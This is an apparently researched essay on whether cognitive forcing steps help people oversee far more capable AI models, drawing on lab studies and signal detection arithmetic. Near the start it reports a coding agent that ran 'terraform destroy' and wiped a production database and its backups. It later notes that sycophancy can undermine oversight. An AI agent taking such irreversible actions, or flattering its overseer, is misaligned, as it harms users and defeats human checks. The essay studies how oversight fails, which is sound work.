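# Whether cognitive forcing interventions keep human overseers alert when supervising far stronger models

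## Overreliance, lost vigilance and the interventions meant to prevent them

A cognitive forcing intervention is a step imposed at the moment of decision that makes a person reason before accepting an output. For example, a hospital might require radiologists to write down their own reading of a scan before the software shows its reading. Doctors developed the idea to prevent diagnostic errors. Researchers in human-computer interaction later applied it to people who work with artificial intelligence (AI), because they often accept an AI's output even when it is wrong. It is less clear whether these steps still help when the AI is much more capable than the person checking it.

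An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's outputs or actions. Some laws now depend on overseers, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires in Article 14 that people oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the job as monitoring a system and intervening when its outputs or use create risks. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so.

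### A deleted database and a wrong proof

On February 26, 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a community offering free data engineering courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that this file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file and did not notice when the agent unpacked it and overwrote the current one.

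The agent then announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. Its stated reason was that this was cleaner than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run. The command deleted the live course platform, the database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about a day later.

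Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to understand the command. He teaches the tool, and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what it does. He had also set the agent to skip its requests for permission, so no prompt interrupted him. He considered the agent's reason for the command but didn't check what the command would do. Terraform can list what a destroy command will remove before it runs, and that list would have shown him the production database. He now reviews every plan himself and runs the commands by hand.

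People who check a model's work can still miss its errors, though. In the same month, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on ten research-level mathematics problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it at first believed the model's proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its view after the challenge's organizers published their commentary and other people analyzed the proof. OpenAI called the exercise a fast sprint, so some of the checking may have been hasty. But it noted that correctness in such specialized fields is hard to establish without expert review.

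In the first case the overseer did not look, whereas in the second, as far as one can judge from outside, people looked but could not tell that the output was wrong. A wrong output gets through either way, but the remedies differ, because a pause or a question can make someone look but cannot supply knowledge they lack. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to identify them, and some effective way to intervene.

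### Overreliance and its causes

Overreliance, broadly defined, means accepting a wrong AI output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which introduced cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions, often uses the term more narrowly to mean following a wrong suggestion when one would have chosen better alone. The broad definition is more useful for judging oversight because it also covers errors accepted by overseers who could never have found the right answer themselves, which matters when the model is very capable.

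Overreliance has several causes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Complacency is checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. An overseer with automation bias may have the contrary evidence on the screen and discount it, whereas a complacent one doesn't look for it. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch, and it affects even people who are trying hard. Habituation is the tendency to respond less to a prompt or warning as it recurs.

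Measuring an overseer's performance requires at least two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. Both are needed because an overseer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but be of no use. If 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, and the overseer rejects 6 of those and 9 of the 90 right ones, the catch rate is 60% and the false override rate is 10%. A third measure, the correction rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with the right answer. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the correction rate equals the catch rate. On more open tasks it can be far lower, because people can sense that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it.

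Writing mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. Much of what remains is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people are bad at monitoring. Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers traditionally made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

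Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the operator lacks the knowledge to check the computer. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If the computer took over because human judgment was inadequate, it is also unclear on what basis the human should overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Skills also fade without practice, so years of monitoring can make a person worse at it. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she concluded, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

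The half-hour limit may not carry over to AI, because someone reviewing code judges a series of separate items rather than watching a dial that hardly moves. The argument about knowledge carries over better and is, if anything, stronger now, because the controllers of 1983 followed rules that an engineer had written down.

### Where cognitive forcing came from

In medicine, doctors often need to check their own first impressions. Croskerry (2003) argued in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent them by learning to monitor their own reasoning.

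Cognitive forcing draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and reliant on heuristics (mental shortcuts), while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. People use System 1 for most decisions, usually with good results, and tend to keep using it unless something makes them reason. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is painful, warm and red. These signs fit cellulitis, a skin infection, and a busy doctor may stop there. A careful history might reveal recent surgery, a period of immobility and oral contraceptive use, which would make a blood clot another possible diagnosis. Any emergency doctor already knows about blood clots, so the doctor in this example only needs a reason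 to ask about the patient's history.

One forcing step is the diagnostic time-out, in which the doctor pauses to review the first diagnosis and consider others. Checklists, long standard in aviation, reduce the reliance on memory. Some rules require the doctor to rule out the worst case, or a diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss, before settling on a milder one. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) collect many such devices in *Cognitive debiasing 2* and note that their force varies widely, from encouraging a good habit to making an error impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. Researchers have since tested several of these steps on clinicians.

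Buçinca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. They doubted that people evaluate every explanation an AI gives, because doing so takes effort. They proposed that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow its suggestions on that basis. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people spot faulty recommendations, but they may backfire if people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. On this view, people need some push to engage with explanations, however good the explanations are.

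Cognitive forcing in medicine assumes that doctors often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it well. Buçinca and colleagues note that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and from putting information together badly, not from a lack of knowledge. An overseer of a far stronger model may lack the knowledge needed to benefit from thinking harder.

### Three families of intervention

In a commitment-first protocol, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues built one around a nutrition task, in which people looked at a photograph of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. Participants first chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could keep or change their choice. The protocol is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift toward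 the first one they see. It also makes disagreement visible, which may lead the person to wonder why the AI chose differently. Some emergency physicians similarly wait to read the nurses' notes until they have examined the patient, a habit that Croskerry and colleagues list under "exposure control". If Grigorev had written down which resources he expected to lose, he could have compared his list with Terraform's. But the method requires the person to form a judgment worth comparing, and few people could do that for a research-level proof.

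A delayed reveal requires less of people. The interface withholds the AI's output for a set time or until the person asks for it. In one design by Buçinca and colleagues, a message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. In another, the person had to click a button to see the suggestion. The delay is meant to keep people from reflexively accepting an answer that is already there, and it gives them time to form their own view. The button is also meant to avoid the resistance that people can feel toward unsolicited advice. However, neither design requires people to use that time to think about the task.

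In forced deliberation, the person sees the output and must answer questions about it before accepting it, such as what it assumes, what would show it to be wrong, or which alternative they have ruled out. The method comes from checklists and the medical advice to "consider the opposite", and it aims to stop people from accepting an output just because it sounds reasonable. Because the person does not have to solve the problem first, forced deliberation suits long plans and agents' actions better than the other two approaches do. For Grigorev, a single question about which state file the command would use might have been enough. However, people can fill in the answers without thinking about them, as Bainbridge observed of log-keeping, and this becomes more likely as they get used to the questions.

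All of these steps take effort, and Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like the stricter ones less. They also suspected that the benefits would depend on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A step that helps only people who enjoy such thinking would be a poor safeguard for a mixed workforce.

### Scalable oversight

A separate line of research, called scalable oversight, tries to help a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable AI system by making the system's work easier to judge. The simplest set-up is consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, much as in ordinary chatbot use. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Researchers hope that each AI will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would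 have missed, leaving the judge a narrower dispute to settle. Debate tries to supply some of the knowledge the overseer lacks, while cognitive forcing targets the overseer's attention, and an organization could use both.

### When the model is far stronger

Most of the thinking behind cognitive forcing assumes that the person and the machine have roughly comparable ability, or at least that the person could do the task alone. A far stronger model changes the overseer's job, first by making errors rarer. A reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day will encounter ten errors a day if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but one every ten days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Each day without an error makes the next check feel less necessary, and outputs accepted without checking are nearly always correct. Bainbridge expected monitoring to lapse under these conditions.

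The errors that remain are also harder to see, since a capable model no longer makes the obvious ones. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the production database. His firm has a commercial interest in such stories, but this kind of error is plausible, because someone reading only the code would not see that it didn't fit the systems around it. In mathematics, thorough checking can take more expert labor than most organizations could afford for routine work. Scientific American reported that, for a later round of First Proof, the organizers paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review, compressing a process that normally takes half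 a year or more.

Finally, stronger models give better arguments for their wrong answers. Scientific American described most of the submissions to the first round of First Proof as "very convincing nonsense", some of which looked credible until experts examined it. Fluent arguments are a particular problem for forced deliberation, because an overseer who has to state an output's assumptions may just repeat the model's account of them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could also undermine commitment-first protocols. If the model receives the overseer's recorded judgment before it answers, it may repeat that judgment with better reasons, and the overseer will take the agreement as confirmation.

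## Theory: what forcing can add when the model is usually right

A forcing step may lead people to reject more of a model's errors without improving their decisions overall, because they may also reject more of its right answers. The balance between these two effects depends heavily on how often the model is right.

### The accuracy of a reviewed model

Suppose a model answers questions that have two possible answers, and a person accepts or rejects each one. Let p be the model's accuracy, f the person's false override rate and c the correction rate, which here equals the catch rate. The final answer is right if the model was right and the person accepted its answer, or if the model was wrong and the person switched to the other answer. Accuracy after review is therefore

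A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

A person who accepts everything has f = 0 and c = 0, so A = p. Review beats this plain deference only if the errors it corrects, (1 − p)c, outnumber the right answers it spoils, pf. In other words, it needs

c/f > p/(1 − p)

To improve on a model that is right 75% of the time, a person must be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 99% of the time, that ratio must be above 99. The reviewer in the earlier example rejected 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6, but the model was right 90% of the time, so the ratio needed to be above 9. On two-answer questions, this fairly diligent reviewer would lower accuracy from 90% to 87%.

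Which answers people override also matters much more than how many they override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong answers and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

Real reviewers often fall short of the break-even ratio. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's own views, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Given how often each kind of disagreement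 arose, these averages imply a correction rate of roughly 0.45 and a false override rate of roughly 0.18. The ratio between them is 2.5, below the 3.3 needed to break even when the AI is 77% accurate. On this rough calculation, people would have done better on average by taking all the advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that if the AI is more accurate than the human, people can do well by always following it, and it is unclear why a human should be involved, except for ethical and legal reasons.

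The formula also gives the benefit of a forcing intervention. The table shows this benefit for models of different accuracy, assuming the correction rate rises by 0.19, as Buçinca and colleagues found in their nutrition experiment.

| Model's accuracy | c/f needed to beat deference | Accuracy gained if c rises by 0.19 | Rise in f that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 4.75 points | 6.3 points |
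| 90% | 9 | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.19 points | 0.19 points |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.019 points | 0.019 points |

At 99% accuracy, 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, and the intervention corrects about two more of them. If it also makes the person reject two more of the 990 right outputs, those rejections cancel the gain. An experiment would need tens of thousands of judgments to detect this 0.002 rise in f.

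### When a missed error costs more than a needless override

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. In pill dispensing, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out, a false alarm is a minor disruption, whereas a missed error can give a patient the wrong medicine. If a missed error costs M and a needless override costs N, review pays when

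c/f > p/(1 − p) × N/M

Suppose one in every 1,000 commands that a coding agent proposes is harmful, and letting it through does 1,000 times as much damage as needlessly blocking a harmless one. A reviewer catches half the harmful commands and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Compared with accepting everything, review lowers the share of right decisions from 99.9% to about 95%, but it also nearly halves the expected damage. If a needless block counts as one unit of damage, accepting all 1,000 commands does 1,000 units and rejecting them all does 999. Review does about 550, of which 500 comes from harmful commands that still get through and 50 from needless blocks.

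This is the main argument for human oversight of rare but serious harm, but it holds only if a harmful command is between about 100 and 1,900 times as bad as a needless block. Below that range, it would be better to accept every command, and above it, it would be better not to use the agent at all. A reviewer who was better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones would be worth having over a wider range.

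Official and academic definitions of oversight also focus on harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective if it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Designs that raise overall accuracy can weaken this kind of protection. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The tiebreaker rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received the advice and disagreed with it. The design was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right.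 If the AI's errors had been dangerous, ordinary advice might have been safer.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A forcing step can raise the catch rate by making people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or just by making them more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

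The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an output. A reviewer who lowers it catches more errors but also rejects more right outputs.

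Researchers can calculate both from the two rates they observe, using methods that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out. If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, then

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

and the criterion is −½[z(c) + z(f)]. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means that the person rejects readily.

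A reviewer who catches half the errors and rejects only 0.5% of right outputs is 100 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. That is barely enough to beat deferring to a model that is right 99% of the time. Since z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.005) is about −2.6, it requires a sensitivity of about 2.6. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an alarm system with that sensitivity. When half the products it inspected were faulty, both its alarms and its all-clears were right 90% of the time. If only 1% had been faulty and the criterion had stayed neutral, about one alarm in twelve would have been right.

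People in experiments fall far short of a sensitivity of 2.6. The rates implied by Berger and colleagues' averages give a sensitivity of about 0.8 across all cases, and about 0.4 on cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 77% of right suggestions and 61% of wrong ones, a sensitivity of just under 0.5. These questions were probably harder than most, because the AI had low confidence on them. Still, people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

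*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common the signals are, how sensitive the detector is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a model is right 99% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, a person should reject an output only if it looks at least 99 times as typical of wrong outputs as of right ones. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.8 almost never sees such an output, so they should accept practically everything. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless override, the same person should use a neutral criterion. They would catch about two-thirds of the errors and reject about a third of the right outputs, which would make the expected loss about 30% lower than if they accepted everything.

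So greater suspicion can be worthwhile even if sensitivity stays the same, but only when misses do serious harm. Some interventions seem to work this way. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a study of how people miss rare targets, false, discouraging feedback led to more false alarms than no such feedback, with no significant difference in sensitivity.

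A similar shift can happen when reviewers have more claims to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, each with an account of how another model had supposedly reached it. The audit models caught nearly all the errors whether the account was short or long. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of right recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five models barely changed, and people may not behave like any of them. Still, forced deliberation also gives reviewers more claims to confirm, so it could cause the same shift. A reviewer who treats every unconfirmed claim as a fault will catch more errors without getting any better at recognizing them.

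### Attention and knowledge

Signal detection theory does not say why sensitivity is low. An overseer who never reads the output and one who reads it carefully but doesn't understand it will both score near zero. To separate them, the catch rate can be split into two factors:

c = a × k

Here a is the chance that the overseer scrutinizes a wrong output, and k is the chance that they recognize the error if they do. Splitting detection this way is a simplification introduced here, not an established model, and it assumes that people accept whatever they don't scrutinize.

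Cognitive forcing acts mainly on a. Suppose it raises a from 0.3 to 0.9. If k is 0.6, as it might be for a doctor checking a familiar diagnosis, the catch rate rises from 0.18 to 0.54. If k is 0.05, as it might be for a non-specialist checking a research-level proof, the catch rate rises from 0.015 to 0.045. Forcing triples the catch rate in both cases, but out of 100 errors it catches 36 more in the first and 3 more in the second.

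Scrutiny also produces false overrides. If a person rejects a share g of the right outputs they scrutinize, and scrutinizes right and wrong outputs equally often, then f = a × g, so attention cancels out of the ratio c/f, leaving k/g. A reviewer who does worse than deference when checking 30% of outputs will also do worse when checking 90%, and will reduce accuracy by three times as much. With k at 0.6 and a model that is right 99% of the time, g must stay below about 0.6% for scrutiny to beat deference. With k at 0.05, it must stay below about 0.05%, or one right output in 2,000. Few people who can recognize only one error in twenty are likely to reject right outputs that rarely.

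In practice the factors interact. People may already scrutinize the outputs that look most suspicious. If so, forcing leads them to errors that are harder to recognize, and k falls as a rises. But a good question, such as which state file a command will use, can direct attention to the right place and raise k.

A commitment-first protocol depends directly on the overseer's knowledge. Berger and colleagues assume that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them. On two-answer questions, a person can then catch an error only if their own first answer was right, so the catch rate cannot exceed their unaided accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. The questions a far stronger model gets wrong are likely to be hard.

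But an overseer can be much weaker than the model at the task and still have a high k, if the output is easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people reviewing court documents with an AI assistant. Working alone, people did worse than the assistant on every requirement, yet people who used it caught most of its mistakes. They could presumably compare its claims with the document, which is easier than finding everything that matters without help.

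Practice may also raise k if people learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found tentative evidence that human–AI teams did better in studies that gave participants feedback on whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with better results only when combined with such feedback. The reanalysis compared different studies and did not vary feedback experimentally. Overseers of very capable models may also struggle to learn this way, because they seldom see errors and may not find out when they have missed one.

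### The cost of checking

So far, we have assumed that a forcing step can simply raise *a*. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people choose how much to check. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, perhaps without being aware of it, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues therefore dispute that overreliance is an inevitable product of mental shortcuts.

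They tested this in five online studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also gave an explanation, such as a highlighted path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The first study varied maze size. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones, where following a path takes much less work than finding one. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too.

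They then changed how hard the explanation was to use. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than the highlighted path and was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people gave up more pay to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read, which suggests that they valued explanations for the effort they saved.

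On this account, cognitive forcing works by making reliance take more effort. Accepting a suggestion normally takes one click. If people have to wait 30 seconds or write down an answer first, they save less effort by not thinking, so more of them may decide to engage. But the extra step doesn't make it easier to check the suggestion.

That becomes a problem when the model is much stronger. Suppose that catching an error saves ten hours of rework, and that a reviewer who checks has a 60% chance of recognizing one. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, a check is worth up to 90 minutes of the reviewer's time. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth less than four minutes. If the reviewer also has only a 5% chance of recognizing the error, the figure drops to 18 seconds. A stronger model's outputs are also often longer and more difficult, so a real check takes more time. The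 account therefore predicts that overseers will do only what the forcing step strictly requires, such as typing a plausible answer into the box, and then accept the output. This would be sensible from their point of view, especially if a missed error mostly harms someone else.

It also predicts that making checks easier and raising personal stakes would help more than adding steps. The list of resources that Terraform prints before destroying them is an easy check, much like the path that turns blue.

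The mazes are a favorable case, though. A proposed path is easy to verify, and the simulated AI's explanations always exposed its mistakes, which a capable model's explanations may not do. The stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. The AI was also about as accurate as the participants, who had solved 83.5% of the mazes without help in pilot tests, so the studies did not test what happens when the AI is far better. In medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which, contrary to the researchers' expectations, more complex tasks did not lead to more automation-bias errors. A complex prescription may not be much harder to check than a simple one, but if it is, the effort of checking cannot be the whole explanation.

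## Short laboratory experiments with simple AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing to AI advice in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They analyzed the answers of 199 of the people they recruited. The session took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch.

### The meal experiment

Each participant answered 24 scored questions about photographs of meals. For each question, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement from a second list. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and the right pair about 1% of the time.

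The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which never had many. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so a participant could find the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph.

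Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The rest had one of the three forcing steps: answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see the suggestion. Each person used two designs, one after the other.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
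| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working alone. Cognitive forcing raised the figure to 27%, closing a little under half of the gap. Since people could answer about half of these questions without help, many of those who accepted a wrong suggestion probably had the knowledge to reject it, which is the situation cognitive forcing is designed for.

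But forcing did not improve performance overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the total score by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only one. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% of the time with forcing. People with a forcing step therefore also rejected more good suggestions, which offset most of the gain. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting every suggestion.

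The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. Only about 44 people used each step, and each person saw just three wrong suggestions while using it, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizable difference.

### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues also used four questionnaire items to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% among the high scorers. Among the low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing helps high scorers more and could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

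However, this depends on the measure. The two groups gained almost equally in finding the right ingredient, with high scorers rising from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. Low scorers therefore noticed more of the AI's errors when forced to think, but they had more trouble choosing the best replacement, which fits their weaker performance on the task overall. A forcing step may help most people see that something is wrong, while only the more able or more motivated fix it.

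People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average differences were small, and the overall drops in liking and trust were not statistically significant. The drops were significant among people with a high need for cognition, whose average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. If an employer let its staff switch forcing off, these people, who used it best, might be the first to do so.

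Buçinca and colleagues suggested reserving the most effective interventions for the small share of cases where they would probably improve the decision, guided partly by the AI's own uncertainty. Doing this with a far stronger model would require predicting the rare cases where the model is about to be wrong.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion helps only if they keep a right answer when the AI disagrees. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people decided better if they made an unaided decision before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. But their own results suggest that many people give up a right answer when they see a wrong suggestion. On the questions for which the AI gave wrong suggestions, the group with no AI was right 49% of the time, and participants who answered first gave their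 initial answers under the same conditions. After seeing the wrong suggestion, people in the forcing designs were right only 27% of the time. If the answer-first group was close to that average, many of its members must have found the right ingredient and then abandoned it.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested a weaker kind of commitment. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of fictitious tissue samples. A simulated AI always mislabeled one type of sample, which had a 40/60 split of colors, and labeled the rest correctly. People working alone misclassified only 5% to 7% of the samples the AI got wrong, so its errors were easy to see.

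In the third experiment, which had 197 online participants, doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, although the researchers had expected it to. Half of the participants classified 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI. They got 7% of the misleading samples wrong on their own and 37% wrong with the AI. People who had used the AI from the start also got 37% wrong. Yet about 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

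The experiment tested whether people who had just done the task well by themselves would keep trusting their own judgment, and many did not. It was not a full commitment-first protocol, because nobody judged a sample alone and then saw the AI's label for that same sample.

The other half of the participants used the AI first and then worked alone. When working alone, they still repeated the AI's mistake on 33% of the misleading samples. They also tended to classify ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the direction of the AI's error. In the previous experiment, errors fell when the AI was switched off, but they were still more common than among people who had never used it (18% compared with 5%). This could be a problem for commitment-first protocols used over long periods. The overseer's first answer is valuable because it is independent of the AI's, but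 an overseer who has worked with a model for months may have learned to make the same mistakes.

### Delaying or hiding the advice

Researchers have also tried to protect people's judgment by changing when the advice appears. Buçinca and colleagues based their 30-second wait partly on earlier work in which a slower algorithm led to better results. Their own experiment compared the wait with two other forcing steps, but it had too few participants to show how much the wait contributed.

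What people do before the advice arrives may matter more than how long they wait. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of actual reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative. In their statistical model, a summary shifted people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points if they read it afterward. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second.

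Reading the underlying evidence and recording an opinion first therefore roughly halved the AI's influence. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary even when the summary had influenced them more, so people may not be able to tell when an AI has anchored them. But the experiment measured opinions about cameras and dog leashes, which have no right answers. People who resist an accurate summary will judge worse if the few reviews they read are not typical.

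In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effect of reducing the time people had to answer. Participants were given seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are built so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

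In the second of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot, 72% followed its wrong answers under time pressure and 75% did so with unlimited time. Extra time did little to make people reject bad advice, but it seems to have helped them find the right answer once they had rejected it. Across all three experiments, people who received wrong advice answered correctly in about 6% of cases under time pressure and roughly 18% otherwise. Some of this gap may come from people who ran out of time, because the researchers counted those answers as wrong. Still, the results suggest that a delay helps overseers more if they are already suspicious.

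Making people ask for the advice has a different weakness, because most of them ask for it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose these details because language models tend to make up answers about them, and the model they used was almost always wrong. In one experiment, participants could click to see the AI's answer, and on average they clicked for more than five of the six questions. They were right 11% of the time, compared with 28% for people without AI. In the next experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people were right 7% of the time. Having to click may have helped slightly, but the 11% and 7% figures come from separate experiments.

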